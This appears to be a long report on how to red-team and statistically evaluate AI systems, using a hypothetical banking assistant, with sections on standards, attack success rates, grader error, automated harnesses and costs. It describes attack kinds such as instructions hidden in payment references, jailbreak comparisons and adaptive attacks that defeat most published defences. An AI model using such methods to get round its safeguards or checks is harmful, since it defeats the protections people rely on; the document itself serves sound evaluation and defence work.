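Google DeepMind reported the clearest figures on repeated attempts. It allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests and 50 retries in tests of deceptive behaviour. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tools and extra thinking time, studied failed attempts so it could improve its prompts, and used versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. OpenAI allowed GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges. It also used special training and prompting, but did not say in which evaluations.

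The five blanks don't show that those companies broke the Code. Of the five, only xAI had signed the safety chapter, and some of the models came out before the Code did. Signatories must describe their elicitation to the AI Office but can publish a much shorter summary, so a blank means that the public cannot check the work.

The other three entries are limited too, because they show which techniques the companies used but not whether the testers matched a capable attacker. For example, "tool use" could mean months of engineering or one afternoon with a standard program.

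Meta's disclosure had improved by 2026. The company described its tests of Muse Spark in detail and tested a version without the usual refusals. It ran sensitive evaluations on isolated computers with no external tools, so the results were a "lower-bound estimate". The isolation was a reasonable security measure, but real attackers can use tools, so a low score would have been weak evidence of safety.

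Signing the Code has not guaranteed that developers publish information about their testing. The 2026 index lists Mistral, a signatory, as having published nothing about biological or chemical tests of its Mistral Large 3 model.

### What following the Code proves

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than it offers companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". If a company tested for 20 days but ignored a well-known attack, the AI Office could still find that it had breached Article 55.

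A harmonised standard has more legal force because it carries a presumption of compliance, which a regulator who disagreed would have to rebut. The presumption starts once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The third draft described the Code as a possible "bridge" until such a standard exists for general-purpose models.

Other technical standards have neither status under the AI Act. They can still help show what competent testers do, but that may not be enough. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", much as the German nuclear ruling placed it ahead of common practice. Standards bodies take years to reach agreement, so a published standard may describe what most experts accepted some time ago.

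### The international standards on AI testing

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are writing a series on AI testing under the number 42119. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), released in November, is an overview that describes testing techniques, explains how to use AI performance metrics with them, and matches testing activities to the stages of a system's life. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing, and it mainly gives testers a process. Part 3, on verification and validation, was at the final draft stage in 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

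A separate document on red teaming is still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) is meant to provide definitions, help testers identify risks and ways to attack, and give methods for planning and carrying out an exercise. The project began in April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), still listed it as an approved work item. A contract that requires testing "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-7" would therefore refer to an unfinished standard.

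Singapore proposed Part 8 of ISO/IEC's AI testing standards, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. Part 8 is still an approved work item, and a working group has prepared a draft, although Indiplomacy (2026) reported in April that Singapore had "introduced a new international standard". ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes the planned content as definitions, requirements and guidance, including how to interpret and document results.

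Part 8 could become the most useful of these documents for the bank because it covers finished systems that answer written prompts. But its title limits it to "text-to-text" systems, and the bank's assistant also moves money. A test that examined only the assistant's written answers could miss an unauthorised transfer.

### European, American and industry guidance

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in late 2025. It sets basic cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and organisations that run the system must test it before putting it into use, with the developer's support. The standard also recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills, but it doesn't specify how long they should test or what result they should reach.

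Following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because it is a European standard (hence "EN") but not a harmonised one. The bank could still use it in negotiations to support its request for help from the model's developer.

The standards meant to give that presumption come from two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. They cover high-risk systems, so they won't settle how developers should test general-purpose models. The quality management standard, already published, covers how a provider organises its work and doesn't specify how hard testers must attack a system.

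In the United States, NIST published AI 600-1, a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, in July 2024. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions, including red teaming for threats such as prompt injection. It also distinguishes between red teams of experts, members of the public, a mixture of both, and people working with AI. Each organisation chooses the actions that suit it, so organisations can follow the guide in many different ways.

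NIST's newer work is narrower. AI 100-2, updated in March 2025, names and classifies attacks on AI systems, which helps testers and buyers agree on what they are discussing. AI 800-2, a public draft from January 2026, covers how to design, run and report automated benchmarks. It should make such tests more reliable, but even a well-run benchmark differs from an attack by someone who adapts.

OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. The guide divides red teaming into tests of the model, the safeguards and other parts built around it, the wider infrastructure, and the system's behaviour in use. This suits the bank's assistant well, because its most dangerous flaws may be in the transfer tool or in how customers and staff use the assistant. The guide has no legal force, but testers can use it now.

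| Document | Stage | Vocabulary | Process | Effort | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Published July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly: 20 business days as an example | Each company sets its own limits |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Approved work item in August 2026 | Planned | Planned | None announced | None announced |
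| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Approved work item with a working draft | Planned | Planned | None announced | Guidance on interpretation planned |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published late 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| CEN-CENELEC drafts for high-risk systems | Unfinished in October 2026 | Planned | Planned | Not settled | Not settled |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Published July 2024 | Yes | Suggested actions | No | No |
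| NIST AI 100-2 | Updated March 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft issued January 2026 | Partly | Yes, for automated benchmarks | No | No |
| OWASP *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | Published January 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | No |

A supplier that says its testing "follows" one of these documents has therefore told the bank little about how hard the testers tried. The bank could require the OWASP guide's four areas of testing in its contract, but it would still have to specify how many days the testing should last, which attacker the testers should imitate and what result would stop the launch.

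## Deciding how much to test and what result is good enough

Most of the laws and standards above leave the hypothetical bank to decide how many attacks its testers should try and how many may succeed. The bank should settle both numbers before testing starts by answering five questions in order. Which harms could the assistant cause, and who would want to cause them? How severe is each harm? How many tries would an attacker get? How many attempts do the testers therefore need? Which result would stop the launch?

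RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) divides its advice into design, implementation, execution and documentation, and all five questions belong to design. Drug researchers learned to answer such questions before running a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recounts that early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, trials had to be large enough to detect the harm, and researchers had to register their plans in advance.

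### Harms, attackers and their budgets

The bank's list might start with three harms: the assistant sends money to a fraudster, reveals a customer's balance to somebody else, or insults a customer. The likely attackers are a fraud ring with its own programmers, a former partner who knows the victim's personal details, and a bored teenager. Ranking the harms takes thought, because a leaked balance could endanger a person who has left a violent partner more than losing 1,000 euros would.

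The bank can use the ranking to decide where to spend its money. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends a similar approach to whole models. Every model would get a cheap initial check, and only capable models or those meant for high-risk uses would go on to expensive safety tests. The bank could check for insults with an automated test and reserve its skilled testers for transfers.

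An attacker's budget is the number of tries the attacker gets before running out of time or being blocked. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1 per cent per try, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The bank partly controls this budget. If it locked an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker with one account would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. A ring with 20 accounts would again have 100 tries, so the bank would also have to detect that the accounts were working together. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a way to predict how many times someone can repeat a prompt before an unsafe answer appears, and suggests using the result to set usage limits.

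### What 300 clean attempts prove

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts to trigger a false transfer and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the testers would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and a higher rate would make that result even less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 per cent. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

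The textbook margin of error is useless when a test finds no failures, because it comes out as zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that this method usually greatly understates uncertainty in small tests.

An upper bound of 1 per cent gives little assurance if a fraud ring has 100 tries. The bank can work backwards from the risk it will accept. To keep the ring's chance of success below 5 per cent, the success rate per try must be below about 0.05 per cent. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 5,800 test attempts without a success, or roughly 58 for each try the ring gets.

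Kaur calculates how often a flawed model would pass a test the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a single failure. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass 59 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time. But a model that fails once in 100 would pass only 0.5 per cent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Kaur concludes that no affordable number of prompts is enough for the rarest failures and that companies need other kinds of evidence. At the bank, that evidence could come from testing the checks in the transfer tool.

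### Thirty versions of the same trick

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but attack prompts rarely are. Testers often write a few templates, such as one in which the customer claims to be a bank employee, and use a program to generate variants. If the assistant resists the first 29 variants of one template, it will probably resist the thirtieth too, so testing that one adds little information.

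The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are for variants of the same template. It is 0 when one variant's result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 when all the variants of a template succeed or fail together. If each template has m variants, n prompts provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones.

Suppose the bank's 300 prompts are 10 templates with 30 variants each, and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the prompts provide as much information as about 19 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

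| Within-template correlation | Equivalent number of independent trials | Approximate upper bound after 300 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Kaur cautions that this calculation is only a rough guide and recommends statistical models designed for clustered data. One of these, the beta-binomial model, lowers the bound in the bank's example from 14 per cent to about 7, which is still seven times the figure the bank would report if it ignored the templates.

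Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because they need some failures to see whether they cluster. They could measure it on an older or deliberately weakened version of the assistant, or assume a high value to be safe. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20 among the 12 best models they tested, using groups of four closely related prompts. But those prompts were simple questions, and results for variants of an attack may be more strongly correlated because the variants share the trick that makes the attack work.

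Anthropic reports that accounting for related questions can more than triple the standard error on popular tests. A tripling is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the data. The remedy is to write more templates. With 100 templates of three variants each and the same correlation of 0.5, the bank's 300 prompts would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the bound would fall to about 2 per cent.

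### One try or many

Kelly and colleagues measured how much a model's answers vary from one try to the next by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and each model answered each question six times. They used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try and 92.4 per cent of the time when it had to be right on all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2 to 63.0 per cent. The gap between the two models grew from 6.6 percentage points to 29.4.

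On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong. Asking each question once will find the consistent failures but miss many of the occasional ones. This is a serious problem for the bank, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Researchers disagree about how many repeats are enough, partly because they want to know different things. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, on a small Llama model, the verdict from a single answer differed from the majority verdict across 20 answers for about 7.5 per cent of prompts, and it recommends at least three answers per prompt. But a majority verdict is the wrong standard for money transfers. A prompt that moves money one time in 20 counts as safe by majority vote, and three repeats would expose it only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent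 for 50 repeats.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. It suggests sampling until the estimate is stable instead of fixing the number of answers in advance. This saves money when failures are fairly common, but can mislead when they are rare. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer once in 1,000 tries on average has a 95 per cent chance of producing 50 safe answers in a row, and the estimate would then look stable at zero.

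Repeating an attack also uses up attempts that could have gone to new ones. A reasonable compromise is to try many different attacks a few times each, then repeat the ones that came close to succeeding. If the assistant began preparing a transfer before it refused, the testers should try that prompt another 50 times.

### When the grader is wrong

Grading errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose an automated grader catches 80 per cent of real failures but also flags 3 per cent of safe answers. If 20 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are real failures, the grader will flag about 16 of them, along with about 29 of the 980 safe answers. The measured failure rate is 4.5 per cent, more than double the true rate of 2 per cent, and most of the flags are false alarms.

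Testers who know the grader's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the bank, this gives (0.0454 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 2 per cent. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates.

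To find the error rates, people have to label a large sample of answers by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of a program that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The program had raised 3 false alarms on 94 pairs, or about 3 per cent, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the bank knew its grader's error rate only that roughly, it could not tell whether 2 per cent of attacks succeeded or none did.

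The formula also works poorly with weak graders. If a grader flags safe answers nearly as often as unsafe ones, the divisor is close to zero, which makes the correction unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). If the measured rate is lower than the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number.

No formula can correct for a grader that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated pass/fail check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 separate defects in them.

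The grading model had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, mostly at the step where a customer confirms an order. But it had no category for such mistakes and nearly always filed them under "brand voice". The pass/fail check did not use the grader's scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The bank's testing could miss unconfirmed transfers in the same way, so the bank should plant a few obvious failures and see whether they reach the final report.

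A grader that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If it catches only one in five real failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 independent attempts with no flags is about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

For transfers, a program can compare the balances of the test accounts before and after each attack to see whether money moved, so the bank doesn't need a grader to interpret the conversation. For harms that need more judgement, people should check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

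### Attacks that nobody tried

An upper bound on the attack success rate applies only to the kinds of attack tested. If 300 malicious prompts typed into the chat window all fail, attacks hidden in payment references might still succeed every time.

Kaur makes the same point about public test sets. The prompts in two popular collections were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to real users' queries. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the collections, because they are meant to resemble attacks and the queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a fairer comparison.

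Real attackers don't choose their prompts at random either. A fraudster who finds one that works will use it again.

Skilled testers can look for attacks that no one has listed, but their work is hard to count in trials. Kaur counts 100 prompts from one expert, each based on the answer to the last, as a single trial. A second trial would require a different expert to start from scratch.

That one trial can still provide strong evidence if the expert is good at telling weak systems from sound ones. Suppose a team can break nine in ten weak assistants but only one in ten sound ones. If the team fails to break the bank's assistant, the odds that the assistant is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the team could instead break 85 per cent of sound assistants, the same failure would reduce the odds by only a third. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, and companies rarely publish real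 ones. The bank could estimate the team's success rate against weak assistants from the share of planted weaknesses that the team finds.

If a team finds nothing new for a week, few weaknesses may remain, or the team may have run out of ideas. Another week of testing by the same people will not show which is true. The bank would learn more by giving the remaining days to new testers who have not seen the first team's notes.

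### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. Their method uses the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not yet produced one.

They estimate this chance, p, for every prompt in a test set and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the set grows. They found that −ln p (the negative natural logarithm of p) tends to shrink by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works 0.01 per cent of the time and the worst in 1,000 works 0.1 per cent of the time. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which means it was multiplied by 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should work about 2 per cent of the time.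 The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. With a margin of that size, a forecast of 2 per cent could mean a true value anywhere from 0.2 to 20 per cent. Even so, the forecast may be more useful than finding no failures in a few hundred prompts.

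The method assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the test and that attackers will not adapt. It also requires many samples without access to the model's internal probabilities. In their more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of up to 10,000 prompts for each substance. The bank's supplier is better placed to do this than the bank, which could ask for the results.

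Newer work has improved the estimates in some settings. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results within a factor of three in 30 of its 35 main comparisons. Producing examples of rare failures efficiently is still difficult. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests methods for doing this, no earlier training method beat simply collecting real examples and training a model on them.

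### Comparing attack success rates

A supplier might tell the bank that 2 per cent of attacks succeed against its model and 6 per cent against a competitor's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The comparison is valid only if both rates measure the same thing and do so accurately.

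One of their examples is a published study that compared two ways of getting round a model's refusals and reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The study generated 392 answers to each request with the higher-scoring method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single answer for the other method. The difference in tries could explain much of the gap, because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

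Chouldechova and colleagues took harmful requests with no tricks in them and repeated each one 50 times, with the model set to give more random answers. Against one Llama 2 model, 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods reached 88 per cent against the same model, although the two studies used different graders.

They also found supposedly harmful prompts that were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In a set of ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A high success rate on such prompts is very weak evidence about safety.

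Using the same grader for both systems does not guarantee a fair comparison. In another of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each system, and the grader correctly judges 80 per cent of the answers from each. It still reports attack success rates of 60 per cent for one system and 46 per cent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

Sometimes it isn't clear what a rate counts. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, which said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five answers to each prompt, but readers could not tell what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

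Before relying on a supplier's figure, the bank should ask how many tries each attack had, what counted as success, which prompts the testers used and how often the grader was wrong. If the supplier can't answer, the bank could run the same small test on both models. The bank can act on a serious weakness without a comparable rate, since a single successful attack proves that the weakness exists.

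### Writing down the pass mark and the stopping rule

The bank now has what it needs to write a plan. Kaur recommends registering the harms, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to launch. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Harm | Attacker's budget | Independent attempts by testers | Result that stops the launch |
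|---|---|---|---|
| Money goes to an account the customer did not choose | 100 tries | 5,800 | One success |
| Another customer's data appears | 20 tries | 1,170 | One success |
| The assistant insults a customer | Not limited | 500 | Five or more insults |

For the first two harms, the number of attempts is high enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the attacker's chance of success is below 5 per cent. For insults, the bank has decided to accept a rate of up to 2 per cent per attempt, and four or fewer insults in 500 attempts is good evidence that the rate is below that.

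Thousands of independent attacks would require thousands of different ideas, which no bank is likely to have. The plan should therefore state the number of templates as well as the number of prompts, and the bank should treat the automated attempts as a minimum. The skilled testers need a separate rule, which could be to work for at least fifteen days and continue until five days in a row produce no new kind of failure.

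Testing should continue after a result that stops the launch. If the testers stopped at the first false transfer, the bank would fix that weakness without learning about the others.

The plan must also cover what happens after a failed test. An assistant that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 attempts with no failures allowed. If the bank took the test up to ten times, making only changes that left the failure rate the same, the chance of passing at least once would rise to about 40 per cent. The bank should record every run, explain what it fixed and use new prompts for the next run.

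A good system can also fail a small test. If the assistant insulted customers in only 1 per cent of attempts, half the accepted rate, it would still fail the 500-attempt test more than half the time. With 2,000 attempts and up to 29 insults allowed, it would pass about 98 per cent of the time, and a pass would be equally strong evidence that the rate was below 2 per cent. A company that believes its system is safe therefore has a reason to pay for more testing.

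Kaur also shows how to derive the amount of evidence needed from the cost of a mistake. If an unsafe launch would cost the bank 4 million euros and an unnecessary delay would cost 40,000, a hundredth as much, the bank should launch only if the odds that the assistant is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If it starts from even odds, the test has to reduce them a hundredfold. This takes 915 attempts with no successful attack if "unsafe" means that 1 per cent of attacks succeed and "acceptable" means that 0.5 per cent do. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about 9,200. The costs and the starting odds are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute them.

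### The argument over self-set pass marks

The bank knows better than any legislator what its assistant can do and how much harm a mistake would do. Regulators also have no agreed method for deciding how much evaluation is proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) warns that without one, rules may be too weak or too burdensome.

However, the company that profits from the launch also chooses the attacker, the grader and the number of attempts. If the bank assumed that a fraud ring had 10 tries instead of 100, it would need about 580 clean attempts instead of 5,800, but its pass mark would look just as strict. Vanschoren proposes that a group of experts from several fields set the threshold at which a model needs deeper safety tests, and calls for protection against companies that game the results.

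A sensible compromise is for the bank to propose the numbers and for someone with no stake in the launch date to approve them before testing. The reviewer should check the attacker's budget most carefully, because a small change in it greatly changes the cost of the test.

People also disagree about zero tolerance for severe harms. Supporters argue that an attacker can reuse or sell any method that works, so one false transfer in a test could become thousands in real life. They add that a limit of zero is easy to understand and hard to negotiate away when launch is near.

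Critics reply that nobody can show that the true failure rate is zero. A limit of zero also rewards weak testing, as pass marks generally do. This matters because, as Vanschoren notes, many language models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. If no model can pass a rigorous test, companies will either never launch their models or use a weaker test.

The bank can satisfy both sides by measuring the model and the whole system separately. It could accept a model that attackers trick into requesting a false transfer in, say, up to 1 per cent of attempts, provided that the transfer tool blocks every such request. The bank would fix the number of attempts in advance and allow no false transfer to go through in any of them. The testers should then attack the model and the transfer tool together, because a fraudster who can control the model's requests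 will look for one that the tool lets through.

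## What automated test harnesses can and cannot show

The hypothetical bank plans 5,800 attempts to trigger a false transfer, more than its testers could reasonably type by hand. Most will have to come from an automated harness, software that sends many attack prompts to an AI system, scores the answers and writes a report. A harness is good at checking for known weaknesses and detecting when old ones return, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the system would resist a determined attacker. A company that only wants a report can also get one very easily.

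### The parts of a harness

Garak, promptfoo and Microsoft's PyRIT are open test harnesses that specialise in finding weaknesses in AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, also open, is a more general tool for testing models. The four use different names for similar parts, so a buyer who reads reports from several testers has to work out which terms correspond.

| Part | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | Inspect |
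|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack library | Probes | Datasets | Plugins | Datasets |
| Ways to vary or deliver a prompt | Buffs | Converters and attacks | Strategies | Solvers |
| Connection to the system | Generators | Targets | Targets | Model providers |
| Grader | Detectors | Scoring engine | Graders | Scorers |
| Record | Log of each run | Memory | Saved results and a report | Logs |

A run begins with the attack library. In promptfoo, each plugin generates prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. *Red team Configuration* lists plugins for several of the bank's concerns, including unauthorised access to data, leaks between customers' sessions, and instructions hidden in text that the assistant reads.

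The harness then needs a connection to the target, and where it connects determines what the test covers. If the bank connects the harness directly to its supplier's language model, the test will skip the transfer tool, the login and the bank's own instructions. None of the tools requires this. Garak works with anything from a bare model to a full application with tools and safeguards. According to PyRIT's *Architecture*, a target can also be a storage location that the assistant will read later, so the bank could have PyRIT write to the payment records of its test accounts.

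Many harnesses can also use a second AI model as the attacker. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how this works in promptfoo. The attacker model writes a prompt suited to the application, the harness sends it and captures the response, and a grader model grades the response as a pass or fail.

Other components rework existing prompts. A PyRIT converter can rephrase one prompt in 100 ways. A report might count these as 100 tests, although they are far from independent.

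The grader may be a keyword search or an AI model. One of Inspect's standard graders uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the user chooses a different model. The bank should choose a different one, because a model that doesn't recognise an answer as harmful while writing it may not recognise it while grading either.

At the end, the harness adds up the results. Garak sends each prompt several times, because the model's answers vary, and reports a success or failure rate for each pair of probe and detector. Its log also keeps every prompt, response and score, according to garak's *FAQ*. An auditor can learn much more from the log than from the summary, because the log lets them read the prompts and check whether the scores make sense. Some harnesses also sort the results under the headings of laws and standards.

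People still have to decide what to test. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists four steps to take before testing begins: setting the scope, understanding the system, identifying threats and designing attack scenarios. A harness can generate possible scenarios, but people have to judge which harms matter most to the bank's customers.

### What 10,000 prompts cost

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that each attempt uses 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output, counting the attacker model, the assistant and the grader together. A run of 10,000 attempts would then use 50 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. With prices per million tokens, the cost is:

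cost = 50 × input price + 10 × output price

| Model used for all three jobs | Input price | Output price | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $800 |

The prices for the two GPT-6.2 models are the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026. The other two come from a separate OpenAI list and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

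The token counts are guesses, and a real run could cost several times more. If the three models reasoned at length before answering and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, the GPT-6.2 Sol run would cost $1,100. An attacker model that tried ten rounds of conversation per attempt would multiply the original bill by about ten. *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, from Netguru, a consultancy that ran promptfoo on AI agents, adds that every test triggers the agent's full workload. At the bank, that could include database searches and calls to the transfer tool.

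Even so, experts cost far more than the $200 run. Software Secured, a Canadian security company, advertises penetration tests of AI systems starting at $10,800, which is 54 times as much. A conventional red team exercise, which covers a whole organisation and not specifically its AI, typically costs a mid-sized company $40,000 to $80,000, according to TrustedSec, which sells them.

The comparison understates the cost of the harness because it leaves out the people who read the results. At one minute per answer, reading all 10,000 would take about 167 hours, or 21 working days, and cost more than 31,000 euros at 1,500 euros a day. Reading a sample of 500 would take about one day. The bank can afford to run almost any number of prompts, but it has to choose which answers a person will read. A company that runs a harness and has nobody read the answers pays almost nothing, and its report may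 look just as impressive.

### Where harnesses earn their place

The best argument for a harness is its coverage. It can try hundreds of known weaknesses in several languages overnight, including the dull ones, so that an expensive expert can work on the transfer tool instead. Srivastava and colleagues also describe ASTRAL, an automated method that generates its own test prompts and exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test sets did.

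Another advantage of a harness is that it can send exactly the same prompts next month, whereas a skilled tester's best idea may never occur to anyone again. If an attacker model writes the prompts, it may produce different ones each time, so the bank should save the prompts from one run and reuse them when it wants a comparison.

Repeatable tests are especially useful after a change, because a new version of the model or a small edit to the bank's instructions can undo an earlier fix. Promptfoo's *AI Red Teaming for complete first-timers* describes teams that run their tests on every change to the software or the model and block the change if the results fall short. Promptfoo can also label each run with the version of the software, so teams can find the change that caused a problem.

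A daily run would also help the bank detect unannounced updates by the supplier. If the bank changed nothing and failures rose from 100 to 200 in 10,000 prompts, the rise would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the bank should ask the supplier what had changed. A rise from 5 to 10 in 500 prompts could easily be due to chance, so a very small daily run would detect only large changes.

These uses all compare a system with an earlier version of itself, and harness scores are much less informative without that comparison. Garak's FAQ says the tool's results do not have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes don't share a scale, so a system that passes 95 per cent of one probe and 80 per cent of another isn't necessarily weaker against the second kind of attack.

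Garak offers a partial remedy by comparing a system's score with those of recent models. Garak's *Calibration* warns that a system can compare very well and still have a low pass rate, because the other models did badly too. Suppose the other models resist 20 per cent of a probe's attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A model that resists 35 per cent would score +1.5, which garak describes as much better than average, although nearly two-thirds of the attacks succeed. A high relative score therefore does not show that a system is adequately protected, just as the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* were found unseaworthy for lacking working radio receivers even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

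### What fixed lists of attacks miss

In 2024, before most of today's tools existed, Feffer and colleagues warned about security theater, partly because human testers had stuck to the easiest harms. Hiring people therefore does not guarantee a thorough test. Microsoft later published eight lessons from red teaming 100 of its generative AI products. As Srivastava and colleagues summarize them, automation increases coverage, human oversight remains indispensable, and red teaming differs fundamentally from running a benchmark.

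*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) provided much stronger evidence on that last point. It tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Many defences of this kind had faced only static tests or automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

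The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system's defences. They tested each defence under its original test procedure, using the method they thought most likely to beat it. Some of the attackers were programs that used the results of one attempt to improve the next. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attackers had not merely fooled the grader.

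Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The clearest comparisons come from defences that faced static and adaptive attacks in the same test environment:

| Type of defence | Static attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Two that add to or rearrange the model's instructions | As low as 1% | More than 95% for both |
| One that trains the model on known attacks | 2% | 96% |

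Separate filters did little better. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four tested, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth.

If the bank relied on a defence of this kind, a static harness could correctly report a 1 per cent success rate for the attacks on its list. But a fraud ring that spent a few weeks adjusting its approach might succeed nearly every time. Running more prompts from the same list would not reveal this.

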